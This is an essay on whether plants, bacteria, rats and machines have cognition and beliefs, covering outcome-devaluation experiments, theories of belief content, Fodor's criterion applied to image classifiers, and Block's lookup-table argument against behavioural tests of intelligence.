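*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a review from September 2026, finds that the two sides of the plant intelligence debate disagree less about the data than about how to interpret them. Apart from the pea experiment, this is true of much of the debate. For example, both sides accept that thale cress changes its defences when it detects the vibrations of a chewing caterpillar, but they disagree about whether to call this cognition.

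Pamela Lyon (2006) distinguished two approaches to studying cognition. Researchers who take the anthropogenic approach start with human abilities such as believing, reasoning and planning, and look for similar abilities in other creatures. Those who take the biogenic approach start with what cognition does for living things, which have to find food, avoid harm and keep their internal conditions within survivable limits. They look for the processes that help organisms do this, and expect human thought to be an elaborate version of them. Lyon thought a full account would need both approaches, but starting from biology makes it natural to include bacteria and plants from the outset.

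Fred Adams (2018), in *Cognition Wars*, argued that this changes the subject. As Sims explains the argument, cognition requires states that are about things in the world, that are true or false, and that involve concepts. To show how having information differs from having a concept, Adams described someone who feels a room getting warmer. Warmth in a gas is the average energy of its molecules, so the person's senses also register a rise in molecular energy. But the person can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules. For Adams, the senses of plants and bacteria carry information, but these organisms don't think about anything in one way rather than another. He compared a plant that folds its leaves in the cold to a garage door that stops when its sensor detects an obstacle.

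Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that plants are much more flexible than garage doors. Roots respond to gravity, water, minerals, salt and neighbouring plants, and their response to one often depends on the others. In one experiment they describe, researchers split each pea plant's roots between two pots, one with a steady supply of nutrients and one with a variable supply. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when it met their needs, and more in the variable pot when it did not. In another experiment, peas put more roots into soil where nutrients were increasing, even when other soil was richer at the time.

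These results make the garage door a poor comparison, but a root that favours increasing nutrients may be behaving quite like a bacterium in a gradient. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo acknowledge this, and accept that a plant might combine its many sources of information by simple rules, such as letting a high enough salt concentration override gravity. Their philosophical objection to Adams is more convincing. He allowed that anticipating the future sounds like a cognitive ability, but denied that plants really anticipate the sunrise when their leaves turn to face it during the night, because they presumably have no representations of the future. This assumes that cognition must involve representations, which is part of what is in dispute.

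Sims agrees with Adams that cognition requires intentionality, meaning states that are about something, but denies that these states must involve concepts. Many cognitive scientists study abilities that don't seem to need concepts. For example, a baseball player can catch a high ball by running so that it stays steady in his field of view, without working out where it will land. Sims proposes that intentionality comes in degrees, which he measures mainly by how far ahead an organism can prepare for things it has not yet encountered.

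Sims's example of the weak end is wild yeast, which prefers to feed on glucose. When the glucose around it starts to decline, some strains begin making the enzymes they need to digest another sugar, galactose. This uses energy, and they may start as much as 3.8 hours before the glucose runs out. Sims describes the yeast's internal activity as directed at the coming shortage. This activity can be wrong, as when a small dip in glucose triggers the preparation although there is plenty left. Human beliefs and plans are at the strong end, since they may concern events years away and need not lead to any action.

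This answers the complaint that biogenic theorists treat everything an organism does as cognitive, because Sims excludes reflexes and other purely reactive processes. He also excludes a robot cell that learns to predict its surroundings and act in advance, because, he argues, its predictions don't serve the survival of a whole living system. If one part of an organism's metabolism fails, all its other parts are in danger, whereas a robot's parts can usually work or fail separately. Sims suspects that a machine would need something like a metabolism to qualify as cognitive, but he leaves defending this claim for later. The yeast and the robot may therefore anticipate equally well while only the yeast counts as cognitive, so his account no longer tests how flexibly a system behaves.

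### Shirts, paramecia and classifiers

Jerry Fodor drew the line in a different place. In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), he challenged a slippery-slope argument. On this argument, if we explain people's behaviour by saying they represent the world, it seems arbitrary to deny representations to paramecia (single-celled pond organisms), and then perhaps even to thermostats.

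Fodor's answer depends on which properties a system can respond to. Some properties, such as temperature, light intensity and the concentration of a chemical, appear in laws of nature, and he called these nomic. Others, such as being a crumpled shirt, do not. Every crumpled shirt obeys the laws of physics, but there is no law about crumpled shirts as such. People can recognise crumpled shirts even though they come in almost any colour, material or shape and share no single physical effect that a sensor could detect.

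When a paramecium moves in response to light, a law linking the light to the movement may be all the explanation we need. No such law can explain how someone picks out a crumpled shirt. Fodor concluded that the person must detect other properties, such as the pattern of light reaching their eyes, and infer from them that this is a crumpled shirt. That inference requires an inner state that represents the thing as a crumpled shirt. On Fodor's criterion, a system has mental representations if it can respond selectively to properties that aren't nomic, meaning properties that don't figure in laws of nature.

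*E. coli* does not meet this criterion. The concentration of aspartate and the rate at which it rises are both nomic properties, so the bacterium's memory makes no difference. "Being food" is a better candidate for a non-nomic property, since foods have little in common chemically. But in the 1960s Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use, because they resemble ones it can, and ignores some it could feed on, so it is responding to particular molecules rather than to food as such. Being fooled in this way proves little by itself, since people also enjoy saccharin. But a person can also identify food from a label or from what a friend says, and the bacterium has no comparable way to do so.

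Even a successful pea experiment would not have met the criterion. Moving air is a physical stimulus, and the training would only have made it trigger a growth response that light already triggered.

A trained image classifier, a neural network that receives a photograph as a grid of numbers and produces a label, is a much harder case. After training on enough photographs of crumpled shirts, it may recognise them in new photographs about as well as people do, even though there is no law of physics about crumpled shirts. The classifier therefore seems to meet Fodor's criterion, and a spam filter might too, since there are no laws of nature about spam. If we hesitate to say that a spam filter has a mind, then perhaps the criterion is too easy to meet.

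The classifier may be responding to a texture or background that most of its training photographs happened to share, rather than to shirts. Engineers can test this by changing the fabric or moving the shirt to a beach, and classifiers often fail such tests. If one kept passing, we could still say that it responds only to patterns in the numbers it receives, but then we would have to say that people respond only to patterns of light. Fodor could insist that the label must result from an inference, as it does in people. That might be right, but we would have to look inside the classifier to find out whether it makes inferences, because its behaviour won't tell us.

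Fodor's later theory of meaning also raises a difficulty for the idea of a nomic property, because it relies on laws connecting properties such as being a cow with the mental symbols that stand for them. If a reliable connection between cows and a symbol in someone's head is enough for a law about cows, the same may be true of crumpled shirts, and it becomes unclear which properties are supposed to be non-nomic.

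Even if the classifier represents crumpled shirts, it wouldn't believe that there is one in front of it, because beliefs guide action together with desires. The classifier only uses the information to produce the label "crumpled shirt". A household robot would be a better candidate for having beliefs if it collected crumpled shirts when it had ironing to do and steered round them when it had to sweep the floor.

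### Cognition without belief

Adams, Sims, and Segundo-Ortin and Calvo disagree about whether bacteria and plants are cognitive, but none of them argues that these organisms have beliefs. So even if biogenic theorists are right to call bacteria cognitive, it doesn't follow that bacteria have beliefs.

Philosophical theories of belief give little support, to varying degrees, for attributing beliefs to bacteria or slime moulds. Dennett could presumably place *E. coli* a little above the thermostat on his scale of believers, but only if attributing beliefs to it helped us make new predictions about its behaviour. Dretske requires learning, which excludes the bacterium's receptors because they evolved, but perhaps not everything in a slime mould. A slime mould would still need to use its record of quinine as a belief about quinine, and so far the record seems only to change how readily the mould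 crosses quinine.

Sims illustrates what is missing with the belief that black widow spiders are poisonous. There are none in Scotland, so someone who lives in Edinburgh may hold this belief for years without it affecting what they do. Then, on a visit to Los Angeles, they see one in the bathroom and keep away from it. If they were collecting venom for a laboratory, the same belief would lead them to fetch a jar. The methyl groups on a bacterium's receptors also carry information, about how much aspartate there was a few seconds ago, but this information affects only how soon the cell tumbles.

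## Rats that stop working for food they no longer want

There are two ways to explain why a hungry rat presses a lever for food pellets. The natural explanation is that the rat wants the pellets and believes that pressing will produce them. The simpler one is that each pellet that followed a press strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement, until the lever alone could trigger the movement. On the second explanation the rat, like a bacterium in a gradient, is following a short causal rule, and nothing inside it needs to represent pellets. Both explanations predict that the rat will press, so to choose between them, an experimenter has to change how much the rat wants the pellets without teaching it anything new about the lever.

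### Making the pellets disgusting

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with hungry rats in Cambridge. Their procedure, outcome devaluation, had three stages:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food, which arrived whatever they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.
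2. Away from the lever, the experimenters gave some of the rats the food they had worked for and then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. The other rats became ill after eating the free food. Rats avoid a food that has made them sick, so each group developed an aversion to one of the two foods.
3. The rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, and the experimenters counted how often they pressed it.

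In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food.

Each part of the procedure rules out a simpler explanation. If the rats had become ill beside the lever, they might have come to dislike the lever itself. If the lever had still delivered pellets during the test, they could have pressed it, tasted something disgusting and stopped, which would show only that unpleasant results discourage the movement just before them. The free food controls for the possibility that illness makes any rat less active or less interested in eating. Both groups had been ill and had eaten both foods, so they differed only in whether the food they now disliked was the one that pressing had produced. The two aversions also had to be equally strong, which Adams and Dickinson confirmed afterwards by letting the rats earn food again.

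A link between the lever and the pressing movement can't explain the difference, because it should have been equally strong in both groups. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked. The rats seem to have combined what they learned at different times and in different places, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are disgusting. The result also suggests that they had learned to expect a specific food from pressing. If they had expected only food of some kind, an aversion to either food should have had the same effect.

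### A belief about the action and a desire for its result

The result can still be explained without a belief about pressing. A dog may hang around the biscuit cupboard because it has come to associate the cupboard with biscuits, and it may lose interest in the cupboard if it goes off biscuits. In the same way, a rat might approach the lever and paw at it because it associates the lever with pellets. Its behaviour would depend on how much it wanted the pellets, but not on any idea of what pressing does.

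For this reason, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria in a 1990 paper called *The Intentionality of Animal Action*:

- The belief criterion: the action must depend on a belief that it causes a certain outcome. If an experimenter changes what the action causes, the animal should change what it does.
- The desire criterion: the action must depend on a desire for that outcome. If the outcome loses its value, the animal should act less.

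In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restated their position that nobody should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires without experimental evidence that the action comes from the two interacting rationally. Devaluation tests the desire criterion. One way to test the belief criterion is an omission schedule, in which the animal gets the reward only if it does not perform the action.

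Running up to food fails the belief criterion, even though it looks clearly purposeful. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a food bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick at twice its speed, so the bowl retreated from a chick that ran towards it and caught up with one that walked away. The chicks kept running towards the bowl and got food only about 30 per cent of the time. If they had approached because they believed it would get them to the food, experience should have taught them to walk the other way. It seems that they approached because the sight of the bowl signalled food, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a bell. Lever pressing meets the criterion better, since later experiments gave good evidence that its consequences control it.

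Some psychologists describe what the successful rat has learned as an association between a response and an outcome, but a bare association wouldn't explain why the rat presses. Salt makes many people think of pepper, but nobody reaches for the salt in order to get pepper. Heyes and Dickinson have in mind a state with the causal content that pressing brings pellets. Only a state like that would make pressing sensible for a rat that wants pellets. A sceptic could reply that a brain might perform any movement that brings a wanted thing to mind, in which case the rat would behave as if it had the causal belief. Interpretationists would say that behaving this way is enough to have the belief. Representationalists would ask whether the rat can use the same information for anything other than pressing.

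### Can an experiment refute a belief?

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can settle by itself whether an animal has beliefs and desires. Scientists test a hypothesis together with background assumptions, so they can save it from a contrary result by changing one of those assumptions. If a rat keeps pressing the lever after its food has been spoiled, it may still have beliefs and desires, and the experimenters may have failed to change the desire they meant to change.

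Heyes and Dickinson accepted the point and gave an example from Dickinson's own laboratory. Suppose that hungry rats have learned to work for sugar solution, and the experimenter then makes them thirsty instead. Their behaviour changes only if they have previously consumed the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. A careless experimenter who expected thirst to change the value of a drink, and saw no change in behaviour, would conclude that no desire was involved. More likely, a rat has to learn from experience how good sugar solution is when it is thirsty. This makes a rat's desires rather different from a person's, since a person can work out that a drink they have only ever had with meals would be welcome after a run.

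But the two psychologists thought that caution could go too far. People so readily explain behaviour by beliefs and desires that they do it even for sunflowers turning to the light and mimosas folding their leaves. Unless researchers can say when such explanations are unacceptable, anyone who thinks beliefs are real inner states has no reason to take the explanations seriously.

Allen and Bekoff also argued that getting food 30 per cent of the time might be enough for the chicks to keep believing that running towards the bowl works, since gamblers keep using systems that do worse. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this doesn't fit how animals behave on omission schedules over time, and they illustrated the pattern with a pigeon. At first, a small visual stimulus reliably came before food, so the pigeon pecked at it. The experimenters then arranged for pecking to cancel the food. The pigeon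 kept pecking for a while, but since no food came, the stimulus stopped being a sign of food and the pecking died out. Once the pecking had stopped, the food returned, the stimulus became a sign of food again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, being fed on trials when it held back would have been the best possible evidence against that belief, and it should have pecked less. Instead, those trials started it pecking again. This is a strong argument against explaining the pecking by such a belief. It supports the conclusion about chicks a little less strongly, because the data come from one pigeon pecking at a signal, though Heyes and Dickinson say that omission schedules tend to produce the same cycle.

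They also disagreed about behaviour that does not follow rationally from a belief but might still be caused by one. Allen and Bekoff suggested that a predator's search image of its prey, or a bee's cognitive map of its surroundings, might have content even if the behaviour it produces fails both criteria. Heyes and Dickinson agreed that this was possible, but asked how anyone could tell such a state from one with no content unless it could also control behaviour that was rational in the light of that content. Showing that the behaviour is well adapted does not help, because natural selection can make a mindless response look sensible in the conditions where it evolved, as it may have done for the digger wasp's repeated visits to her burrow. Researchers therefore have to change those conditions and see what happens, for instance by making a food bowl move away as an animal approaches it.

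They are right about how to test for beliefs, but failing such a test shows only that a belief doesn't control the behaviour tested. People who try to trace a star while watching their hand in a mirror keep moving the pencil the wrong way, even though they know that the mirror reverses things. Similarly, the runaway bowl experiment shows that a belief about approaching doesn't control a chick's approach, but it doesn't settle what else the chick may believe.

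### How a lever press becomes a habit

An action that passes both tests may later fail them. In 1982 Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded lever presses and others 500, and then devalued the food. According to *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011), the rats with 100 presses pressed less once the food had become disgusting, but the rats with 500 pressed just as much as rats whose food was still good.

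Psychologists call the first rats' pressing goal-directed action and the other rats' pressing habit. A person acts from habit when they turn left towards the office at a familiar junction on a Saturday, even though they know what day it is and don't want to go to work. A habit is learned, but once formed it is close to fixed behaviour, because the stimulus produces the response whatever the result is now worth. The rats with 500 rewarded presses had, if anything, better evidence than the first rats that pressing produced pellets. So even if an animal learned an action through its rewards, a belief and a desire may not be producing the action now. Computer scientists similarly distinguish agents that repeat actions that were rewarded from agents that plan.

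Adams explained his result differently, in a way that would make it weaker evidence against the idea that overtrained rats have beliefs. He suggested that rats at first remember the food in detail, including its taste, but after long exposure register mainly that it is something good. Illness puts rats off a particular taste, so if the overtrained rats expected only "something good", the illness would not have changed that expectation. They would still be acting on a belief about what pressing does, though a vaguer one.

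Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats trained on two or more actions, each with its own food, remained sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. The contrast between foods may have kept the details of each in the rats' memory. To test this, Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson gave two groups of rats long training with about the same amounts of the same two foods. One group earned each food from a different lever, while the other earned one food from a lever and got the second free. Only the rats with two levers remained sensitive to devaluation, so experience of two foods was not enough to preserve that sensitivity. It was still possible that rats pay less attention to free food than to food they have worked for.

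Klossek and colleagues closed this gap by testing 42 children aged three and four. Touching one butterfly on a screen played clips from one cartoon series, and touching another played clips from a different series. Half the children saw both butterflies at once and could choose. The other half saw one butterfly at a time, in a mixed order, so they too worked for both cartoons. Each group earned about ten clips of each kind. The experimenters then made one cartoon boring by playing its three clips five times in a row, and left both butterflies on the screen for a minute without playing any cartoons.

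Children who had been able to choose now preferred the butterfly that had produced the fresher cartoon, while the others showed no such preference. Both groups had earned nearly equal numbers of clips by their own actions, so having a choice seems to have made the difference. Fading memories of the cartoons would be a poor explanation for this result, though it is a little odd to say that a child has formed a habit after about 20 cartoons.

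One explanation is that an animal with a single action soon performs it at a high, steady rate, so it rarely experiences what happens when it does nothing. It then stops getting evidence that its action makes any difference. An animal with two actions regularly finds that doing one means going without the result of the other. If this is right, long training turns an action into a habit by weakening the belief about what the action causes. The desire may be intact, and the overtrained rat may dislike the pellets as much as any other rat.

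An experiment on mice also suggests that an animal can have information that doesn't influence one of its actions. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity of Distinct Actions to Reward Devaluation* reports that extensively trained mice kept pressing a lever after their reward was devalued, but adjusted how often they licked and how often they checked the place where the reward arrived, so they had evidently registered that the reward was worse. We can't conclude that their licking was goal-directed, though, because it might depend on the reward's value the way a chick's approach depends on the sight of food, without any belief about what licking achieves.

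### An irregular change, in rats and people

The long-standing account was that actions start out goal-directed and become habits with practice. More recent results show that the amount of practice is a poor guide to whether an action has become a habit, and that the design of the task can matter more. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial, clearly signalling the rats to press. The 13 rats took account of devaluation after one session of this training, but they quickly became insensitive to it, and they were tested again after only six sessions.

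Other rats go much longer without forming a habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes animals that worked for alcohol. After 50 sessions, and again after at least 100, they pressed the alcohol lever less if they had just had access to alcohol than if they had just had sugar solution. This may be surprising, since compulsive behaviour is often explained as habit. That was the average result, but individual rats differed widely. With further training, some became less sensitive to devaluation and others became more sensitive.

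Sensitivity to devaluation does not always come before insensitivity. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) tested rats at several points between two days and about a month of training, letting them fill up on their reward before each test. The rats were sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training, but not at the beginning or late on. The early insensitivity can hardly be a habit formed through practice. Perhaps the rats had not yet learned which lever produced which result. If so, a failed devaluation test may mean either that a belief has not yet formed or that it no longer controls the action.

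The evidence in people is weaker still. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported that long training made adults less sensitive to devaluation, but other researchers have struggled to get the same result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, as it did for the pigeon, but that test didn't detect habits either.

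People clearly have habits, so these failures probably reflect the laboratory tasks more than they reflect people. An hour at a computer may be too short to form a habit, or people may treat the test as a puzzle and think about what they are doing. The opposite error is also possible. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that some apparent habits are goal-directed actions whose outcome the experimenters never properly devalued. If someone still quite likes the chocolate after eating a bowl of it, they have a good reason to keep pressing the button. Adams and Dickinson guarded against a related mistake by checking how strongly each group disliked its food.

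The irregular results don't undermine the original experiment, because it didn't depend on any theory of how habits form. But they do mean that we can't tell from the length of an animal's training whether its actions are goal-directed or habitual. Each action has to be tested separately, and the result may change from week to week.

### Remembering what, where and when

A rat that passes a devaluation test has used information about the lever in one kind of action. A human belief about black widow spiders, for example, can guide quite different actions depending on what the person wants. Starzak and Newen make this feature central to their account in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*. They call beliefs "decoupled", meaning that they are not tied to any particular behaviour.

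They contrast beliefs with states that register a fact and prompt a response in one step. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect oleic acid, so knowing that an ant has smelled it is enough to predict roughly what the ant will do. The piping plover, a shore bird, pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes near its nest on foot, and lures the predator away. It can learn that a particular person who has often walked past is harmless, but this learning changes only what sets off the display. Once the plover has classified something on foot near its nest as a predator, it has only one response.

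Starzak and Newen propose three criteria for belief:

- The animal has states that carry information, are sufficiently separate from its motives, and can combine with other information and with different desires.
- These states have some internal structure, typically with elements that stand for such things as objects, properties or substances.
- The animal is sensitive to new information, can group together information about the same object or kind of situation, and can adjust its states in the light of new evidence.

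A grey parrot called Alex illustrates the requirement of structure. He could identify the same object as red, as round and as wooden, and could recognise each property in other objects. A creature with only one undivided response to red wooden balls could not have done this.

Starzak and Newen apply the criteria to rats in an eight-arm maze, citing work by Jonathon Crystal and his colleagues. The rats can distinguish morning, midday and evening, tell ordinary food from chocolate, and learn the layout of the arms. They can learn, for example, that finding ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning means there will be chocolate in arm 7 at midday. Starzak and Newen think that a rat that has learned this has a state made up of a kind of food, a place and a time, and that it can recombine these elements when it learns a new arrangement. Rats can also learn that some arms don't matter for a particular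 task, and can treat one maze as two sets of three arms, with two arms left over.

These results satisfy the second and third criteria fairly well, but the first is harder to satisfy. A sceptic could say that ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning is a complicated trigger that sends the rat to arm 7 at midday, just as a stranger near the nest triggers the plover's display. Starzak and Newen reply that the rat's record of the food is partly decoupled, because the rat can combine it with different times and places. But this shows only that the rat can combine the record with other information. To show that the rat can also combine it with different desires, an experimenter would have to change what the rat wants after it has learned where things are.

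Babb and Crystal ran a similar experiment in 2006. Their rats visited arms that held different flavours of food, and the arms with distinctive flavours were refilled after a long delay but not after a short one. After the rats had learned where two of these flavours were that day, the experimenters made one of them less appealing, either by feeding it to the rats until they had had enough or by pairing it with illness. The rats then made fewer return visits to the place where they had found it, but did not avoid the place with the other flavour. A trigger that linked a place directly with a visit would not explain this. The rats must have kept a record of which food was where and used it together with a preference that changed afterwards.

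Similarly, scrub jays can remember what food they hid, where and how long ago, and avoid going back for food that will have rotted. This memory can go days without affecting what they do, so it is decoupled from immediate action. But if they can use it only to recover food, Starzak and Newen would call it belief-like. They treat flexibility as a measure of how much a state resembles a belief, with no sharp point at which belief begins. One animal's states can also be more flexible on some subjects than on others. Vervet monkeys respond to eagles, snakes and leopards with a specific kind of escape for each, but use what they know about one another's relationships in many different ways.

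This is a sensible way to describe the evidence, although it makes the question of whether rats have beliefs less exciting. More surprisingly, Starzak and Newen are also willing to ascribe simple beliefs to honeybees, which learn how the sun moves across the local sky and use this to tell other bees the direction of food, though they acknowledge that bees use such information less flexibly than rats or jays do. Readers who want the word "belief" to mark a large difference between minds may prefer to reserve it for animals that use information more flexibly, but that would be a decision about how to use the word.

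### Can a creature without language believe anything in particular?

Even people who accept that animals have minds may find it hard to say exactly what the rat believes. It doesn't know that chocolate comes from cocoa beans or that arm 7 is part of a laboratory in America. Some philosophers have concluded from such difficulties that animals have no beliefs, or none we could ever identify. A common example is a dog that chases a squirrel and then barks up at a tree. It seems obvious that the dog thinks the squirrel is in the tree.

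Donald Davidson denied this because he thought that a belief gets its content from its place among other beliefs. To believe that a squirrel is in a tree, one needs to believe a great deal about squirrels and trees, such as that squirrels are animals and that trees grow. Each of these depends on further beliefs, and most of them must be true, since someone who was wrong about nearly everything to do with squirrels wouldn't be thinking about squirrels at all. Davidson saw no way to credit a dog with this endless network. In another argument, which Allen (2001) summarises in *Intentionality*, he held that a creature must have the concept of belief to have a belief, and must be able to interpret what others say to have that concept.

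Stephen Stich concluded, more modestly, that a dog may believe something when it barks at the tree, but we can't say what. He allowed that a creature might have far fewer beliefs than we do. But we describe its beliefs in our own words, which get their content from our own network of beliefs. A dog doesn't share that network, so any sentence we use to report its belief will be false, strictly speaking.

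Not every theory of belief runs into this difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains that David Hume thought a belief was a lively image caused by past experience, and that nothing was more obvious than that animals had thoughts. But preferring Hume's theory doesn't remove the problem, because a belief is supposed to explain behaviour through its content, and saying that a dog is barking because it believes something or other explains nothing.

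Starzak and Newen answer that we can find out whether a creature has beliefs before we know what they are. We can make sense of a single bark only if we know what the dog believes, but we can first establish from its behaviour over time whether its information is tied to one response or available for many. In practice the two questions are hard to separate, because an experimenter can't notice that an animal is using the same information again without some idea of what it has learned. Starzak and Newen recognise this worry and suggest treating early descriptions of what an animal has learned as a guide to which animals deserve closer study.

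Their answer to Stich is more persuasive. If reporting a belief required a perfect match between two networks of belief, we couldn't report other people's beliefs either. Nobody shares all their beliefs with people who lived 2,000 years ago, or even with their own neighbours. In an example from Eric Schwitzgebel, a boy comes home in tears after his first day at school, and his mother tells his father that the boy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Even if the boy doesn't know that she is Mexican, his father learns whom he is thinking of and why he is crying. Similarly, when parents explain that their three-year-old painted a picture because she believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, they don't withdraw the explanation on learning that she can't define "uncle".

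Allen adds that research can make such rough reports more exact. We know that squirrels are related to rats, but a dog presumably doesn't connect them. If experiments show which things dogs can tell apart and which they group together, we can describe at length what the dog believes and explicitly exclude the connections it doesn't make. Devaluation experiments do this on a small scale. Adams and Dickinson found that an aversion to the earned food reduced pressing more than an aversion to the free food did, which was evidence that their rats expected one particular food. "Pressing the lever brings those pellets" therefore translates that expectation better than "pressing the lever brings food", though perhaps not perfectly.

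Davidson could accept all this and still insist that the network is too small for any of it to count as belief. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* offers a possible reply. She thinks animals can have reasons for acting within limited contexts, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". For this, an animal's states must be connected with one another, and the animal must be able to make mistakes. But it need not be able to combine every piece of information with every other, as people more or less can. A rat's beliefs about a maze could then be connected closely enough to have content, even if the rat couldn't use them outside the maze.

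The requirement that a believer must have the concept of belief is the hardest to test without language. Davidson argues, roughly, that a creature can't take something to be true unless it understands that it might be wrong. Allen suggests looking for animals that treat their own perceptions as possibly misleading, and describes a case in vervet monkeys. Low-ranking males were less aggressive to an infant when they could see its mother watching through a sheet of glass. When a one-way mirror hid her from them, they were more aggressive, and she later retaliated. After a few such experiences, males in a cage with the mirror spent more time inspecting it than interacting with the infant. They seem to have suspected that they were being watched even though they could see nobody. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, and he heard some of it only in conversation. The males might also have learned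 only to associate mirrors with trouble, without any thought of being seen.

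## A lookup table that answers every question

Unlike a rat, a machine that can hold a conversation can describe its beliefs and desires, and an observer can check whether its later remarks fit its earlier ones. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) described an imaginary machine that would pass every such check, and argued that it would have no thoughts.

### Block's machine

Block started with the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Judges can be gullible, so he considered a stricter standard that doesn't depend on them, under which a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligent" he meant able to think or reason, not clever.

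His machine meets this standard for conversations of up to an hour. English has a finite number of words and a typist can produce only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite too. A huge team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's contributions are sensible. To make the replies sound like one person's, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

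1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. They carry on in this way until the hour is up.

The replies are very flexible. If the judge asks "Do you still want one?", the answer depends on whether the conversation has been about kittens or cigarettes. If the judge mentions that the chocolates Aunt Bertha was looking forward to have made three people ill, she will stop saying she wants them, much as Adams and Dickinson's rats lost interest in the lever. A reply can state a conclusion that follows from two remarks made twenty minutes apart, and the replies stay sensible when the judge rewords a question. No hour-long typed test can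 expose the machine, because the programmers have already supplied sensible replies for every such conversation.

Yet Block said that it had "the intelligence of a toaster". His argument goes as follows:

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly were enough for intelligence, anything with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent, because it only searches a list and copies out the next sentence.
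4. Therefore the capacity is not enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what happens inside the system that produces it.

Premise 3 is the doubtful one. Block defended it with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We can't judge Jones's own ability from those moves. In the same way, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

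Block allowed that a machine could be intelligent even though people designed it. If engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, he argued, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is its own however much the parents did to produce it. He also denied that copying people is what makes his machine stupid. If the list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers, the machine would still only be searching a list. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He couldn't say exactly how rich a system's inner processing has to be, but he thought his machine clearly fell short.

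The machine poses a problem for Bennett's unity condition, which depends on patterns in behaviour. No simple rule covers all of Aunt Bertha's replies, and they suit her because the programmers chose them, not by accident. But Bennett also suspected that mechanisms serving the same goal should overlap physically, and the machine stores each conversation separately.

### How big the table would be

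If a vocabulary has *V* words, there are *V* × *V* sequences of two words and *V*ⁿ sequences of *n* words. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives the figure for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of 100 words:

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

An hour of typing at 40 words a minute produces 2,400 words, which allows 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Most of these are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves too many for a lookup table. Block considered an estimate that allowed only 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, a figure he admitted was arbitrary. Even then, there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 sentences.

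He suggested two ways to save space. The programmers could use Basic English, which has 850 words, but that still allows 850¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁹³, sequences of 100 words. They could also arrange the conversations as a branching tree with only one reply to each remark, so that only the judge's words multiply the branches. With the original vocabulary, if the judge types 50 of the 100 words, the tree needs about 10²⁰⁰ branches. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than an atomic nucleus. So even if each of these cubes could hold a whole branch, the universe would be too small to hold the tree for a conversation of two and a half minutes.

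### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated the longest Turing test such a machine could pass, given the physical limits on storing and moving information. In his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts it at no more than a few seconds.

Block had replied in advance that his machine need only be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. He was right, but people who talk to an actual machine usually want to know whether its behaviour is good evidence that it thinks. A line of footprints in the snow is good evidence that someone walked past, even though a boot on the end of a stick could have made them. We have much stronger evidence against Block's explanation than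 against the boot on a stick, because his table is physically impossible. If a machine talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge chooses, it can't be looking up whole conversations. Shieber similarly argues that a Turing Test can reveal the extra conditions that its critics say intelligence requires.

Ruling out the table doesn't tell us how the machine does produce its answers. Dennett suggested amending the behavioural standard so that a system must reply sensibly without its search growing exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block pointed out that this concedes his conclusion, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought the amended standard might still admit machines that don't think, such as a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. This example is less convincing than the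 table, because such a computer would keep track of everything in your brain, including whatever your beliefs consist of. Block admitted that he hadn't argued the case fully.

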